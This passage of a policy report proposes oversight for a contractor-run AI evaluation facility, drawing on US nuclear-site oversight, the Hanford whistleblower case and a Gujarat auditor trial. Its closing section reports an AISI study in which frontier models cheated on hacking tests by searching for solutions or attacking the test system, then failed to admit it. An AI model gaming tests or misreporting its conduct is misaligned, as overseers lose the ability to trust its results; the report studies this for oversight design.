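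Headquarters officials answered that any judgement of these systems is subjective and that it was enough to require contractors to have such a system. They also warned about perverse incentives, with some justification. One contractor had graded an issue too low, which avoided attention and deeper analysis, while another had graded one too high and wasted effort. A bonus for having few serious issues would encourage contractors to grade issues too low.

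GAO points to a more promising tool that the department already uses for other business systems. Contracts can define an acceptable system and let officials withhold payment if faults make its information unreliable. Payment then depends on whether the operator's records are accurate, which a sponsor can check, rather than on how good they look.

The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to define effectiveness with measurable criteria. But it had already agreed with the Safety Board in 2022 that it needed better criteria, and in January 2026 headquarters officials knew of no concrete steps to write them.

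### The Safety Board and the safety rules in late 2026

The Safety Board's strengths are that it works on site and publishes what it finds. Its resident inspectors work at the most hazardous sites, and their weekly reports supplied much of the public record of the 2013 plutonium pause at Los Alamos. The inspectors kept working during the federal shutdown in fiscal year 2026. DNFSB (2026) reported in an April letter that some NNSA contractors had continued significant work during the shutdown with little direct observation by federal staff.

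The board cannot issue orders. The department does not have to follow its recommendations, ExchangeMonitor notes, but the secretary must respond to them publicly. After the department rejected a recommendation on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the board asked for a yearly report on improvements there. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for that report.

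The board is meant to have five members by law, but it lost its quorum of three in February 2025. Another member left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations and could offer only informal advice. Lee was still the only member on its letterhead in July 2026. In November the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) criticised the White House for not nominating enough members. Congress contributed to the problem with the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which, GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains, stopped members in most cases from staying on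 after their terms expire.

The board's access has shrunk as well. In a July letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight requests the department had explicitly refused in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. NNSA excluded the board's staff from a regular call about safety at its sites and stopped sending them weekly reports from Y-12. It also withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. The board could not complete a review of Pantex's electrical testers, which protect nuclear explosives from stray current.

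NNSA argued that some of this material recorded unfinished decisions or concerned facilities outside the board's remit. The second argument has some merit, because the board's authority covers only defence nuclear facilities. But the law requires the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to what the board considers necessary, and the board says the redactions also hid information about facilities that it does oversee. The board is a party to this dispute, but its letter gives dates and quotes refusals, and the department could easily correct any errors in them. The access problems had not ended by 23 November, when Neugeboren (2026) covered the restrictions at the Nevada test site in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

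The public also has access to less of what the board learns. In July, the board suspended publication of many of its routine reports on the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

Meanwhile, the department is rewriting the rules that these overseers enforce. In August it announced that the first phase of a modernisation project, formerly called Project Velocity, had revised or cancelled about 58 directives. Of these, 34 are in Lawrence Berkeley's contract, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). The department says that the changes free scientists from paperwork without weakening safety, while the Arms Control Association suspects that the purpose is to weaken the rules. The number of directives is not enough to show who is right, since some may have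 been useless. Keeping the drafts from the Safety Board is harder to defend, because the board could have pointed out which directives were useful. In May the department also added expiry provisions to several of its regulations.

The department had already rewritten its safety directives for a programme of experimental reactors without publishing them. Lyman (2026) objects in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that vague standards replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements. The rewritten directives cover private companies' reactors, not the laboratories generally. NNSA has fewer people to enforce any version of the rules. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* GAO's finding that the agency has lost more staff than it had recently gained.

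### How much oversight is too much

Many people who know the laboratories well think they have too much oversight. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress and led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, examined how NNSA was governed. *Governance Panel to Congress* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reported that Augustine told a House hearing the "NNSA experiment" had failed, and that Mies called its model "fundamentally flawed". A commission on the national laboratories argued in 2015 that the department should decide what it wants from them and give them more freedom in how to do it.

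The argument concerns both cost and responsibility. Under cost reimbursement, the sponsor pays for its own inspectors and for the contractor's staff who prepare for them, answer them and track their comments. When officials approve each step, a manager who followed an approved procedure can blame the officials, while the officials can say they relied on the manager's expertise. At Brookhaven, for example, laboratory and department officials jointly postponed the monitoring wells that would have revealed the tritium leak, and afterwards neither group was clearly responsible for the decision.

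Supporters of closer oversight had answered much of this criticism at a hearing in September 2012, after the Y-12 break-in. According to the American Institute of Physics, GAO's Mark Gaffigan agreed that micromanagement wastes federal money. But both he and the inspector general, Gregory Friedman, concluded that the Department of Energy needed more effective oversight. Friedman wanted officials to trim oversight with a "scalpel rather than a cleaver".

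The Y-12 break-in is awkward for the critics because NNSA was already overseeing the site roughly as they recommend. It had told officials to watch results and leave methods to the contractor, and the results looked fine until the break-in. One break-in cannot show that lighter oversight fails in general, and the policy was badly explained, so it was not a fair test of the idea. Still, judging by results works worst for security and safety, since a poorly protected site can go years without an incident.

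The critics are probably right about approvals and paperwork, but wrong if they also want to give up direct checks. The sponsor of an AI evaluation facility can let the operator choose the tools, staff and methods, and require approval for very few documents. It should keep the right to inspect anything without notice and to stop a dangerous run. Neither right takes much of the operator's time when nothing is wrong.

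### How many closed issues to reopen

Direct checks can be cheap. Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether the operator closes issues properly. It draws some closed issues at random and looks at whether the repair happened and worked. If a share *p* of all closed issues are bad, the chance that *n* random files are all good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad file, the sponsor needs

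(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of issues wrongly closed | Files needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | 6 |
| 25 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

If bad files were as common as in the Hanford review, a headquarters official who pulled the files on six serious issues would very probably have found one, in about a day or two of work. But finding one bad file shows only that the error rate is above zero. Even at a tolerable error rate of 2 percent, a sample of 29 files would contain at least one bad file 44 percent of the time. A sponsor that acts only when it finds at least two in a sample that size would act about 11 percent of the time if the error rate were 2 percent, and about 80 percent of the time if it were 10 percent.

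The calculation assumes that the sponsor chooses the files and that its reviewer recognises every bad closure. If the reviewer misses half of them, finding a 10 percent problem takes 59 files instead of 29. The sample also has to include low-grade issues, because contractors had filed violations as suggestions. Sampling cannot find faults that nobody recorded, so the sponsor also needs automatic monitoring and its own checks of raw logs, especially for rare events such as a model reaching the internet.

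### An oversight plan for the example facility

The example facility is small enough for a handful of people to oversee. Suppose the sponsor spends $250,000 a year on each of six officials, including overheads, $400,000 on outside inspections, and $600,000 on an independent panel. The total of $2.5 million is about 4 percent of the facility's budget and less than the cost of two evaluations. The numbers in the following plan are proposals.

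1. **One log of problems, open to the sponsor.** The operator records every fault in a log that officials can read at any time. The contract defines the grades with examples, and any contact between a tested model and an outside system automatically gets the top grade. If staff lower a grade, the log alerts the sponsor.

2. **Officials who can intervene.** At least four of the six should be able to configure a sandbox and read a transcript. The contract states that any of them may stop a run on the spot. Officials should use this power once in a drill during the first month, so that nobody later believes they lack it.

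3. **Expiry dates for workarounds.** If a monitor breaks and the operator substitutes a person watching a screen, the substitute lasts 14 days. After that the test stops unless an official approves an extension in writing. Pantex already required federal approval for such substitutes when Y-12 did not.

4. **A quarterly sample.** The sponsor draws 29 closed issues at random from all grades and also reads every top-grade issue. At two hours a file, the sample takes one official about a week and a half. Two bad closures oblige the operator to recheck everything it closed that quarter.

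5. **An unannounced test of the alarms.** Once a year inspectors from outside the sponsor's site office make a harmless program try to leave the sandbox. They measure how long it takes until a person stops it, because a monitor that merely sends a signal may be as useless as the equipment at Y-12. Nobody at the operator sees the plan beforehand. Repeat tests of the models themselves need the same secrecy.

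6. **A definition of "effective".** The assurance system passes if the operator itself finds at least four in five of the serious faults discovered that year, wrongly closes fewer than 10 percent of issues, and meets every deadline for notifying the sponsor. If it fails, the sponsor withholds the process part of the fee and doubles its sample until the system passes again. The inspector general should have access to the same records.

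7. **A panel that can outlast a political dispute.** Three outside experts can visit the facility, interview staff and publish their advice, with dangerous details removed. The sponsor answers in public within 30 days. Members stay until their successors arrive, which would prevent the Safety Board's quorum problem. If the sponsor or operator refuses the panel access to something, the panel publishes the refusal.

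8. **A minimum number of overseers.** If fewer than four of the six federal posts are filled for more than 30 days, or a government shutdown sends the officials home, the operator suspends tests that involve internet access or models without safeguards. It can carry on with safer work. The sponsor then feels the cost of its own vacancies in delayed evaluations, and has a reason to fill them.

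## Making it safe for staff to report problems

Most of a sponsor's checks rely on faults already recorded. Whether staff record faults and pass them up depends largely on what they expect to happen to someone who does. In 2010, engineers on a nuclear waste project at Hanford saw a senior colleague lose his job there the day after he objected to a decision.

### How bad news got lost at Hanford

The Energy Department hired Bechtel to build the Waste Treatment Plant, designed to turn millions of gallons of radioactive sludge into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at Bechtel's subcontractor URS, led a study of 28 technical problems. The only one still unresolved by October 2009 was how to keep the waste mixed in certain tanks. Tamosaitis feared that poor mixing could let explosive hydrogen build up or plutonium clump together and start a nuclear reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times'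 *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015).

Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve the issue. Bechtel wanted it closed by June, and a $6 million fee was at stake, according to the allegations summarised by appeals judge Marsha Berzon (2014) in *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc*. Bechtel announced that the issue was closed. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 safety and environmental concerns to a project meeting and emailed consultants, hoping they would object too. On 2 July URS took him off the project, and it later gave him a basement office and nobody to supervise.

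Emails in the court record show pressure from above. The Energy Department sent a message about Tamosaitis and invited its recipient to use it "to accelerate staffing changes". Bechtel's project director forwarded the message to a URS manager with the words "Walt is killing us". The manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day.

ExchangeMonitor's *Senator Offers Support to WTP Whistleblower* (2014) reported that Bechtel and URS denied retaliating and said they had planned the whistleblower's departure for months. Varabedian's *Senators urge protection of Hanford whistleblower* reported that URS called his 2013 layoff a cost-cutting move. The two accounts may both be partly true. The word "accelerate" suggests that some change was already coming, but the emails make it hard to believe that his objections did not affect the timing.

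URS argued that Bechtel alone was responsible for the removal, but Berzon held that an employer can be liable even if it retaliates only to please a customer. In August 2015, before any jury had decided the case, AECOM, which had bought URS, settled for $4.1 million while still denying retaliation. A separate suit against Bechtel failed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015).

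Tamosaitis had also written to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages. The Board investigated whether the project's culture was safe and left the retaliation claim to others. Its *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) found that the project already knew about the technical issues in his letter and was tracking them, so his removal did not hide them. The harm was that people who saw him removed concluded that persistent dissent could end their own time on the project.

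Other bad news did get lost. In July 2009 a Bechtel study examined how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air, which affects how much radiation could reach people off the site. It found a speed of 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second, but the project kept using the department's less cautious figure of 1.0. Two senior department officials testified that nobody had shown them the study, but another witness testified that the department knew all about it by October 2010. That autumn the department hired a consultant, who arrived at the same range.

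The other witness was a nuclear safety expert who declined to defend the department's figure at a public hearing. Afterwards, a top department manager berated the expert in front of colleagues. A different report, finished in August 2010, showed that plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than the project's safety analysis assumed. Nobody acted on it until February 2011. Once staff reviewed it, the contractor running the waste tanks stopped work on the affected tanks.

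The usual safeguards did not help much. One expert told the Safety Board that employees avoided the department's programme for raising concerns because they thought its staff would "bury issues". An earlier departmental review had found that most employees did not fear retaliation, but managers had escorted interviewees to the interviews.

The Safety Board asked the energy secretary to take charge of repairing the culture, find out whether other sites had the same problem, and review how Tamosaitis had been treated without turning the review into a legal fight. The secretary approved a plan in December 2011. According to ExchangeMonitor (2019), the board closed its recommendation in July 2019, satisfied that the department had dealt with the underlying causes. By then, the department had halted construction of two of the plant's main buildings over technical doubts.

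*URS May Seek Up to $650,000 From DOE for Executive Testimony* (Nartker, 2014) reports that by mid-2014 contractors had been reimbursed more than $3 million for legal costs over Hanford whistleblowers, so taxpayers were helping to fund the defence against people who had tried to warn them. Bechtel and AECOM later paid $125 million to settle allegations of deficient work and illegal lobbying, according to the Department of Justice. Tamosaitis and two other former managers had brought that case and stood to share $31.25 million, the National Law Review reported. An equal share would have given Tamosaitis more than twice his retaliation settlement, so US law may reward reporting false billing better than reporting a hazard.

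### Reporting at Los Alamos since 2018

Burdensome procedures, as well as fear, can discourage staff from reporting problems. When Triad took over Los Alamos, it found that the laboratory's rules required so many procedural steps for issues graded medium or high risk that staff rarely used those grades. GAO reported in 2022 that Triad had removed some of these steps in 2020. Triad also had teams check a random sample of repairs and set up worker-led safety groups, in which about 465 people had taken part by January 2021. Some managers reported incidents in which they were the main people involved. Federal officials thought that staff were finding more problems before an accident or an outside inspector exposed them.

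Reporting still varied, with some groups logging almost any abnormal event and others waiting until an event crossed a formal threshold. A few incidents also resembled earlier ones. In February 2021, titanium welding shards caught fire in a waste drum at the plutonium facility. The safety analysis had left out certain chemical reactions, the same kind of omission that the Safety Board linked to the 2014 drum rupture. In August 2020, a worker using a wet vacuum without training flooded part of the facility, which delayed work on plutonium pits by three weeks, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO finds that Los Alamos safety culture ‘needs improvement,’ according to NNSA* (2022).

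The improvements seem real, but much of the evidence comes from Triad and NNSA, the agency that chose it. NNSA's evaluation for 2020 listed a "reduction in criticality incident reporting" as an accomplishment. That could mean fewer incidents or fewer people willing to report them.

### Measuring safety culture

Sponsors try to measure safety culture with surveys, interviews, workplace observation, and counts of reported problems. After Hanford, the Energy Department used both independent reviews and contractors' self-assessments, so GAO could compare the quality of the two in its 2016 audit of whistleblower protection.

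Outside experts ran the independent surveys and used consistent questions, and between 62 and 92 percent of staff responded. At four sites, 60 to 70 percent of the contractor employees who responded agreed that management does not tolerate retaliation. The self-assessments were much weaker. Some login screens warned employees that the system might monitor their activity, and some questions were leading or combined two issues. One survey at the Savannah River Site could not show what most of the group thought, because only 18 of 97 people answered it, after an employee questioned whether the folder holding the replies was anonymous.

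People also disagreed about what counts as a good score. Hanford's contractor was pleased when 63 to 74 percent of respondents said they could raise concerns without fear. Independent reviewers found 72 to 80 percent agreement with a similar statement but marked the area as needing attention. The reviewers were right to worry, because sometimes only one engineer knows about a fault. If a quarter of engineers are afraid to speak up, there could be a one in four chance that nobody else hears about it.

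There is some evidence that workplaces with better scores on safety culture surveys are safer. *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all those in the country, with measures of each site's performance at the time and afterwards. Sites with better scores tended to do better on several measures, though the links were modest.

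Although thousands of people answered, the study compares only 63 sites, so a correlation below about 0.25 is hard to distinguish from chance. Even a correlation of 0.4 would account for only 16 percent of the differences between sites. Correlations also cannot show whether a good culture prevents trouble or a trouble-free year makes staff think well of their managers. A sponsor can use a survey to decide where to look, but should not use it to set a fee.

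Counts of reported problems need even more care, because they depend on how many faults occur and on how many of those staff report. A sponsor can separate the two roughly if automatic monitoring finds faults independently of staff:

estimated faults = staff reports × monitor findings ÷ faults found by both.

Suppose staff at the example facility report 10 faults in a year and the monitor finds 12, of which 3 are the same. The estimated total is 40 faults, so staff reported a quarter of them. The next year staff report 18 and the monitor finds 10, with 6 in common, and the estimate falls to 30. Reports have risen by 80 percent while estimated faults have fallen by a quarter, so a sponsor that looked only at the number of reports would have punished the facility for improving. The method assumes that staff and the monitor don't tend to notice the same faults, and the estimate is only rough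 with numbers this small.

### Legal protection and its limits

Nuclear workers have fairly strong protection on paper. Under the Energy Reorganization Act, which Tamosaitis used, an employee only has to show that reporting a problem contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Employees have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if it hasn't ruled within a year. The Energy Department also has its own programme for contractors' staff, Part 708.

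Neither would normally help a tester at an AI facility sponsored by another department. The most useful federal law would be section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which Congress began as a trial in 2013 and made permanent in December 2016. It protects employees of most federal contractors and subcontractors when they report a substantial and specific danger to the public, a breach of law related to the contract, or gross mismanagement. They may report to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employer cannot make them waive these rights.

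Since 2025, some laws have also begun to protect AI workers specifically. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California's law and include independent contractors, but like the other pending AI bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

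| Law | Whom it protects | Gap at a contractor-run AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Reorganization Act | Workers who report nuclear safety violations | Does not cover AI hazards |
| Part 708 | Staff of Energy Department contractors | Does not cover other agencies' contractors |
| Section 4712 | Staff of most federal contractors and subcontractors | Excludes intelligence agencies; does not protect leaks to the press |
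| California's 2025 act | Certain employees of frontier developers | Does not cover an outside operator's testers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and subcontractors' staff | Covers breaches of specified EU law, not every technical worry |

The exclusion of intelligence agencies matters if the National Security Agency sponsors the tests. A less obvious gap affects staff who doubt a test's findings. A tester who thinks a colleague's elicitation was too weak may be right about something important but unable to point to a broken law or a specific danger.

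The GAO audit shows that much can go wrong even where a law applies. Its auditors studied 87 complaints filed under Part 708 from ten sites, a sample that does not represent the whole department. Employees had to file motions and argue before an administrative judge, which is difficult without a lawyer. The judge's office dismissed one complaint as too vague, then rejected the added detail on appeal because it described the events differently.

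Some contractors put their employee concerns programme inside the human resources or legal department, which would also defend the company against a retaliation claim. One programme manager told GAO that the company's top lawyer pressed her to change her conclusion after she confirmed an allegation of safety violations. The government department's own programme sometimes sent complaints back to the contractor. At one site it transferred 14 percent of them and referred another 26 percent, and the rules did not require it to first ask the person who had complained.

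The department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in twenty years, and in 2013 it decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its policy. It has since fixed some of these problems. A January 2017 rule lets it fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, and a 2019 order sets out when it may pass a complaint back. By GAO's latest count, the department had carried out four of the six recommendations. The one still open calls for regular independent measurement of whether employees are willing to speak up.

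### Rules for an AI facility

Tamosaitis waited five years for his settlement. A law that compensates people afterwards is worth having, but a facility also needs rules to ensure a warning reaches someone who can act on it the day it is raised. The time limits below are proposals.

1. *Any tester may stop a run, including a junior one and a subcontractor's.* The Energy Department's worker-safety rules already let laboratory staff stop work in the face of serious hazards, but mainly to protect people on the site. An AI facility should extend the right to danger to outsiders and to doubts about containment. The stop procedure has to save the logs and close live connections. Someone who does not manage the evaluation decides within 24 hours whether to restart, and writes down why. False alarms are affordable. If a stop wastes $50,000 and a ten-month closure would cost $50 million, stopping pays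 even if only one stop in a thousand prevents a closure.

2. *Staff can go around the operator.* They should have a named contact at the sponsor, and also at the inspector general's office and the responsible committee of the legislature, because at Hanford some of the pressure came from the sponsor's own officials. Each office needs someone cleared to receive hazardous details. Nobody passes a complaint back to the operator without the consent of the person who made it, unless there is immediate danger.

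3. *Dissent goes on file, with an answer.* A tester who disagrees with a technical decision writes a page, and the responsible manager replies in writing within five working days. Both go to the sponsor with the draft finding; whether to publish them is a separate decision. Any study that contradicts a safety assumption goes to the sponsor within 14 days of completion, even if nobody has reviewed it. Under that rule, Hanford's particle report would have reached the department in about two weeks instead of six months.

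4. *No secrecy agreement blocks a safety report.* This has to apply to employment contracts, severance deals and the agreements under which developers hand over their models. Developers can reasonably insist that trade secrets stay out of the newspapers. They cannot be allowed to keep a containment failure from the sponsor or the legislature.

5. *Subcontractors' staff have the same rights.* The contract URS relied on let its customer demand the removal of any employee it found "otherwise objectionable". An AI sponsor should strike out wording like that. If the operator wants to remove anyone who raised a concern in the past year, whoever employs them, it first sends its reasons to the sponsor's inspector general, who has ten days to object. Managers can still suspend someone's access at once for a genuine security risk, on full pay.

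6. *The operator pays for its own retaliation.* The sponsor does not reimburse legal costs while a retaliation case is open, and it never reimburses them if the employee wins. If the operator settles, it has to convince the inspector general that the claim was weak before it recovers anything.

7. *Outsiders run the survey.* They use the same questions each year, send the results to the sponsor and the operator at the same time, and publish no breakdown for groups of fewer than ten people. If fewer than 70 percent of staff reply, the outsiders hold confidential interviews away from the site to find out why.

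The sponsor should test these reporting routes before anyone needs them. When officials practise stopping a run in the first month, a volunteer from each shift could also practise stopping one and send a practice complaint to every contact on the list. If a message goes unanswered, or the volunteer's manager hears about it first, the sponsor will have found the fault before anyone risks their job by making a real complaint.

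## Producing risk findings that can be trusted

A facility can contain its tests and protect staff who speak up, and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. Somebody may pick a lenient tester, pay for a particular answer, restrict the tester's access, choose easy tests or score doubtful results generously. The person who signs the findings may also have something to lose from bad news. Most of these distortions are hard to study because nobody knows the true answer. The exception is how testers are chosen and paid, which economists have studied in a large experiment.

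### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions in three seasons and report to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false readings. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit estimated to cost 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

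With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that had to file this type of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
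2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

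Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The old system was largely corrupt. The auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent over it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
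| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain this, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and those firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned them to.

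Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

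The emissions result is less certain than the honesty result. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the effect to about 0.11. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but every plant in the new system got that change at the same time.

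The regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the trial, explains that software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say either. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that helped fund the trial, found that the on-site back-checks had still not started four years later. Officials read the audit reports instead. This is a serious omission because an assigned auditor with a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

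### What carries over to AI

A testing company that a developer hires has almost the same conflict of interest. Back-checks are useful at a public facility too, because its operator depends on developers for access to their models.

Two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same AI model because one put more work into elicitation, whereas competent teams measuring a pollutant in the same pipe with the same equipment should find similar amounts. A disagreement between AI testers is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than it would be in pollution testing. Paying testers to match a back-check could also backfire, because they would learn to copy the second team's methods even when their own were better.

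The effect on the plants may not carry over to AI developers at all. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A sponsor without comparable powers might get more honest reports without changing developers' behaviour.

The Gujarat case suggests a warning sign that is easy to check. If a facility's scores bunch just below the level that would trigger extra safeguards, the sponsor should reopen some of those evaluations. But with 40 evaluations a year on different subjects, the pattern could take years to appear.

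### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a similar arrangement for AI in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They want the federal government to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, finance them through fees from developers that opt in, and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary.

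Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer accredited private auditors to direct testing by federal agencies, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode agencies' capacity for neutral technical oversight. This argument also counts against their own proposal, because a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure. Whoever appointed its head could influence which auditors kept their accreditation.

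A bigger weakness is that participation is voluntary, so developers can stay out if they expect a bad finding or leave after getting one. In Gujarat, plants could be closed by law for failing to file an audit, and about 30 percent still filed none in a given year. The government could put some pressure on developers by buying AI systems only from those that take part.

Neutral assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only three firms can test a model for biological risks and two of them have worked for its developer, only one is left and there is no choice to make. New auditors also need time to learn a complicated system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work such as financial audits. For AI, two-year assignments followed by a compulsory change of auditor might be suitable.

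These objections are reasons to make participation compulsory and train more auditors, but they don't justify letting developers keep choosing their own auditors. A sponsor with a single operator could also use a clearinghouse for the smaller job of picking who repeats the operator's tests.

### What the developer lets testers see

An independent tester can still only test what the developer provides. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly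 at how the company manages risk. At level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and those organisations would gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful, because a reader who sees "level 1" knows that the auditor took a good deal on trust.

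Brundage and colleagues grade audits of whole companies, and auditors at the higher levels might examine training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. A facility that tests individual models needs a narrower scale, such as this one:

| What the developer provides | What testers can establish | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The connection that customers use | What an ordinary user can get from the model | What it could do without its safeguards |
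| A version without refusal training, with its full written reasoning | Much of what the model can do when it cooperates | Whether further training would reveal more |
| The weights, with permission to train the model further | A better estimate of what a thief could get from it | Whether it is the same version the developer uses |
| Training records, internal logs and staff interviews | Whether the developer's account fits the evidence | Whether the developer hid or altered records |

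Testers should narrow their conclusions when their access to a model is limited. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models break the rules of hacking tests and whether their written reasoning shows it. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of the analysis of reasoning.

Developers have good reasons to protect some of this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team go to the company's premises to see the most sensitive information under a strict confidentiality agreement. The facility should then state in its findings which conclusions rest on evidence that only they saw.

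### Choosing a test the model has not seen

The developer should not choose the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of checking those the developer has picked. Otherwise, a developer worried about its model's chemistry skills could give auditors a rigorous biology test instead.

Even a well-chosen test loses value if its questions leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems in a 100-question test without having seen them, but it memorized the answers to 20 of the 100 during training. It will score about 60. Staff can look for a leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. But if the scores were 60 and 50 percent, they would need nearly 200 questions of each kind to distinguish the gap from chance.

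NIST's blind-testing programme is designed to prevent such leaks. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside experts can contribute the private datasets, and each published result lists the dataset, the task, and the score with its uncertainty. The programme launched with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it from three tests to hundreds. It is too early to know how well it will work at that size. Developers decide whether to submit a model, so the published rankings may favour models whose developers expected them to do well.

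A facility that tests for dangerous capabilities could keep its test questions sealed, but only for models it can run on its own computers. If it reaches a model through the developer's servers, somebody there could save the questions. The facility should keep its best questions for models it runs itself, and treat any question it has sent to a developer's servers as no longer secret.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders cannot object to a badly written question they never see. A second group of experts should therefore check the sealed questions before use. The facility can publish questions once it has retired them, unless they are hazardous.

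### Scoring models that cheat

AISI's July 2026 study covered five models. In its hacking tests, a model had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated network while staying within set rules. AISI counted it as cheating when a model took a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against the rules. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the system that ran the test.

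All five models tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) lists rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI treats such figures as minimums because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks training methods matter a lot.

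Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating as well. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The headline of Constantin's article is slightly too strong, because AISI measured attempts to cheat, and a failed attempt does not raise a model's score. AISI staff read the transcripts by hand for every evaluation it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating affected the results, though they could have missed some. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The US testing center, then called CAISI, built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

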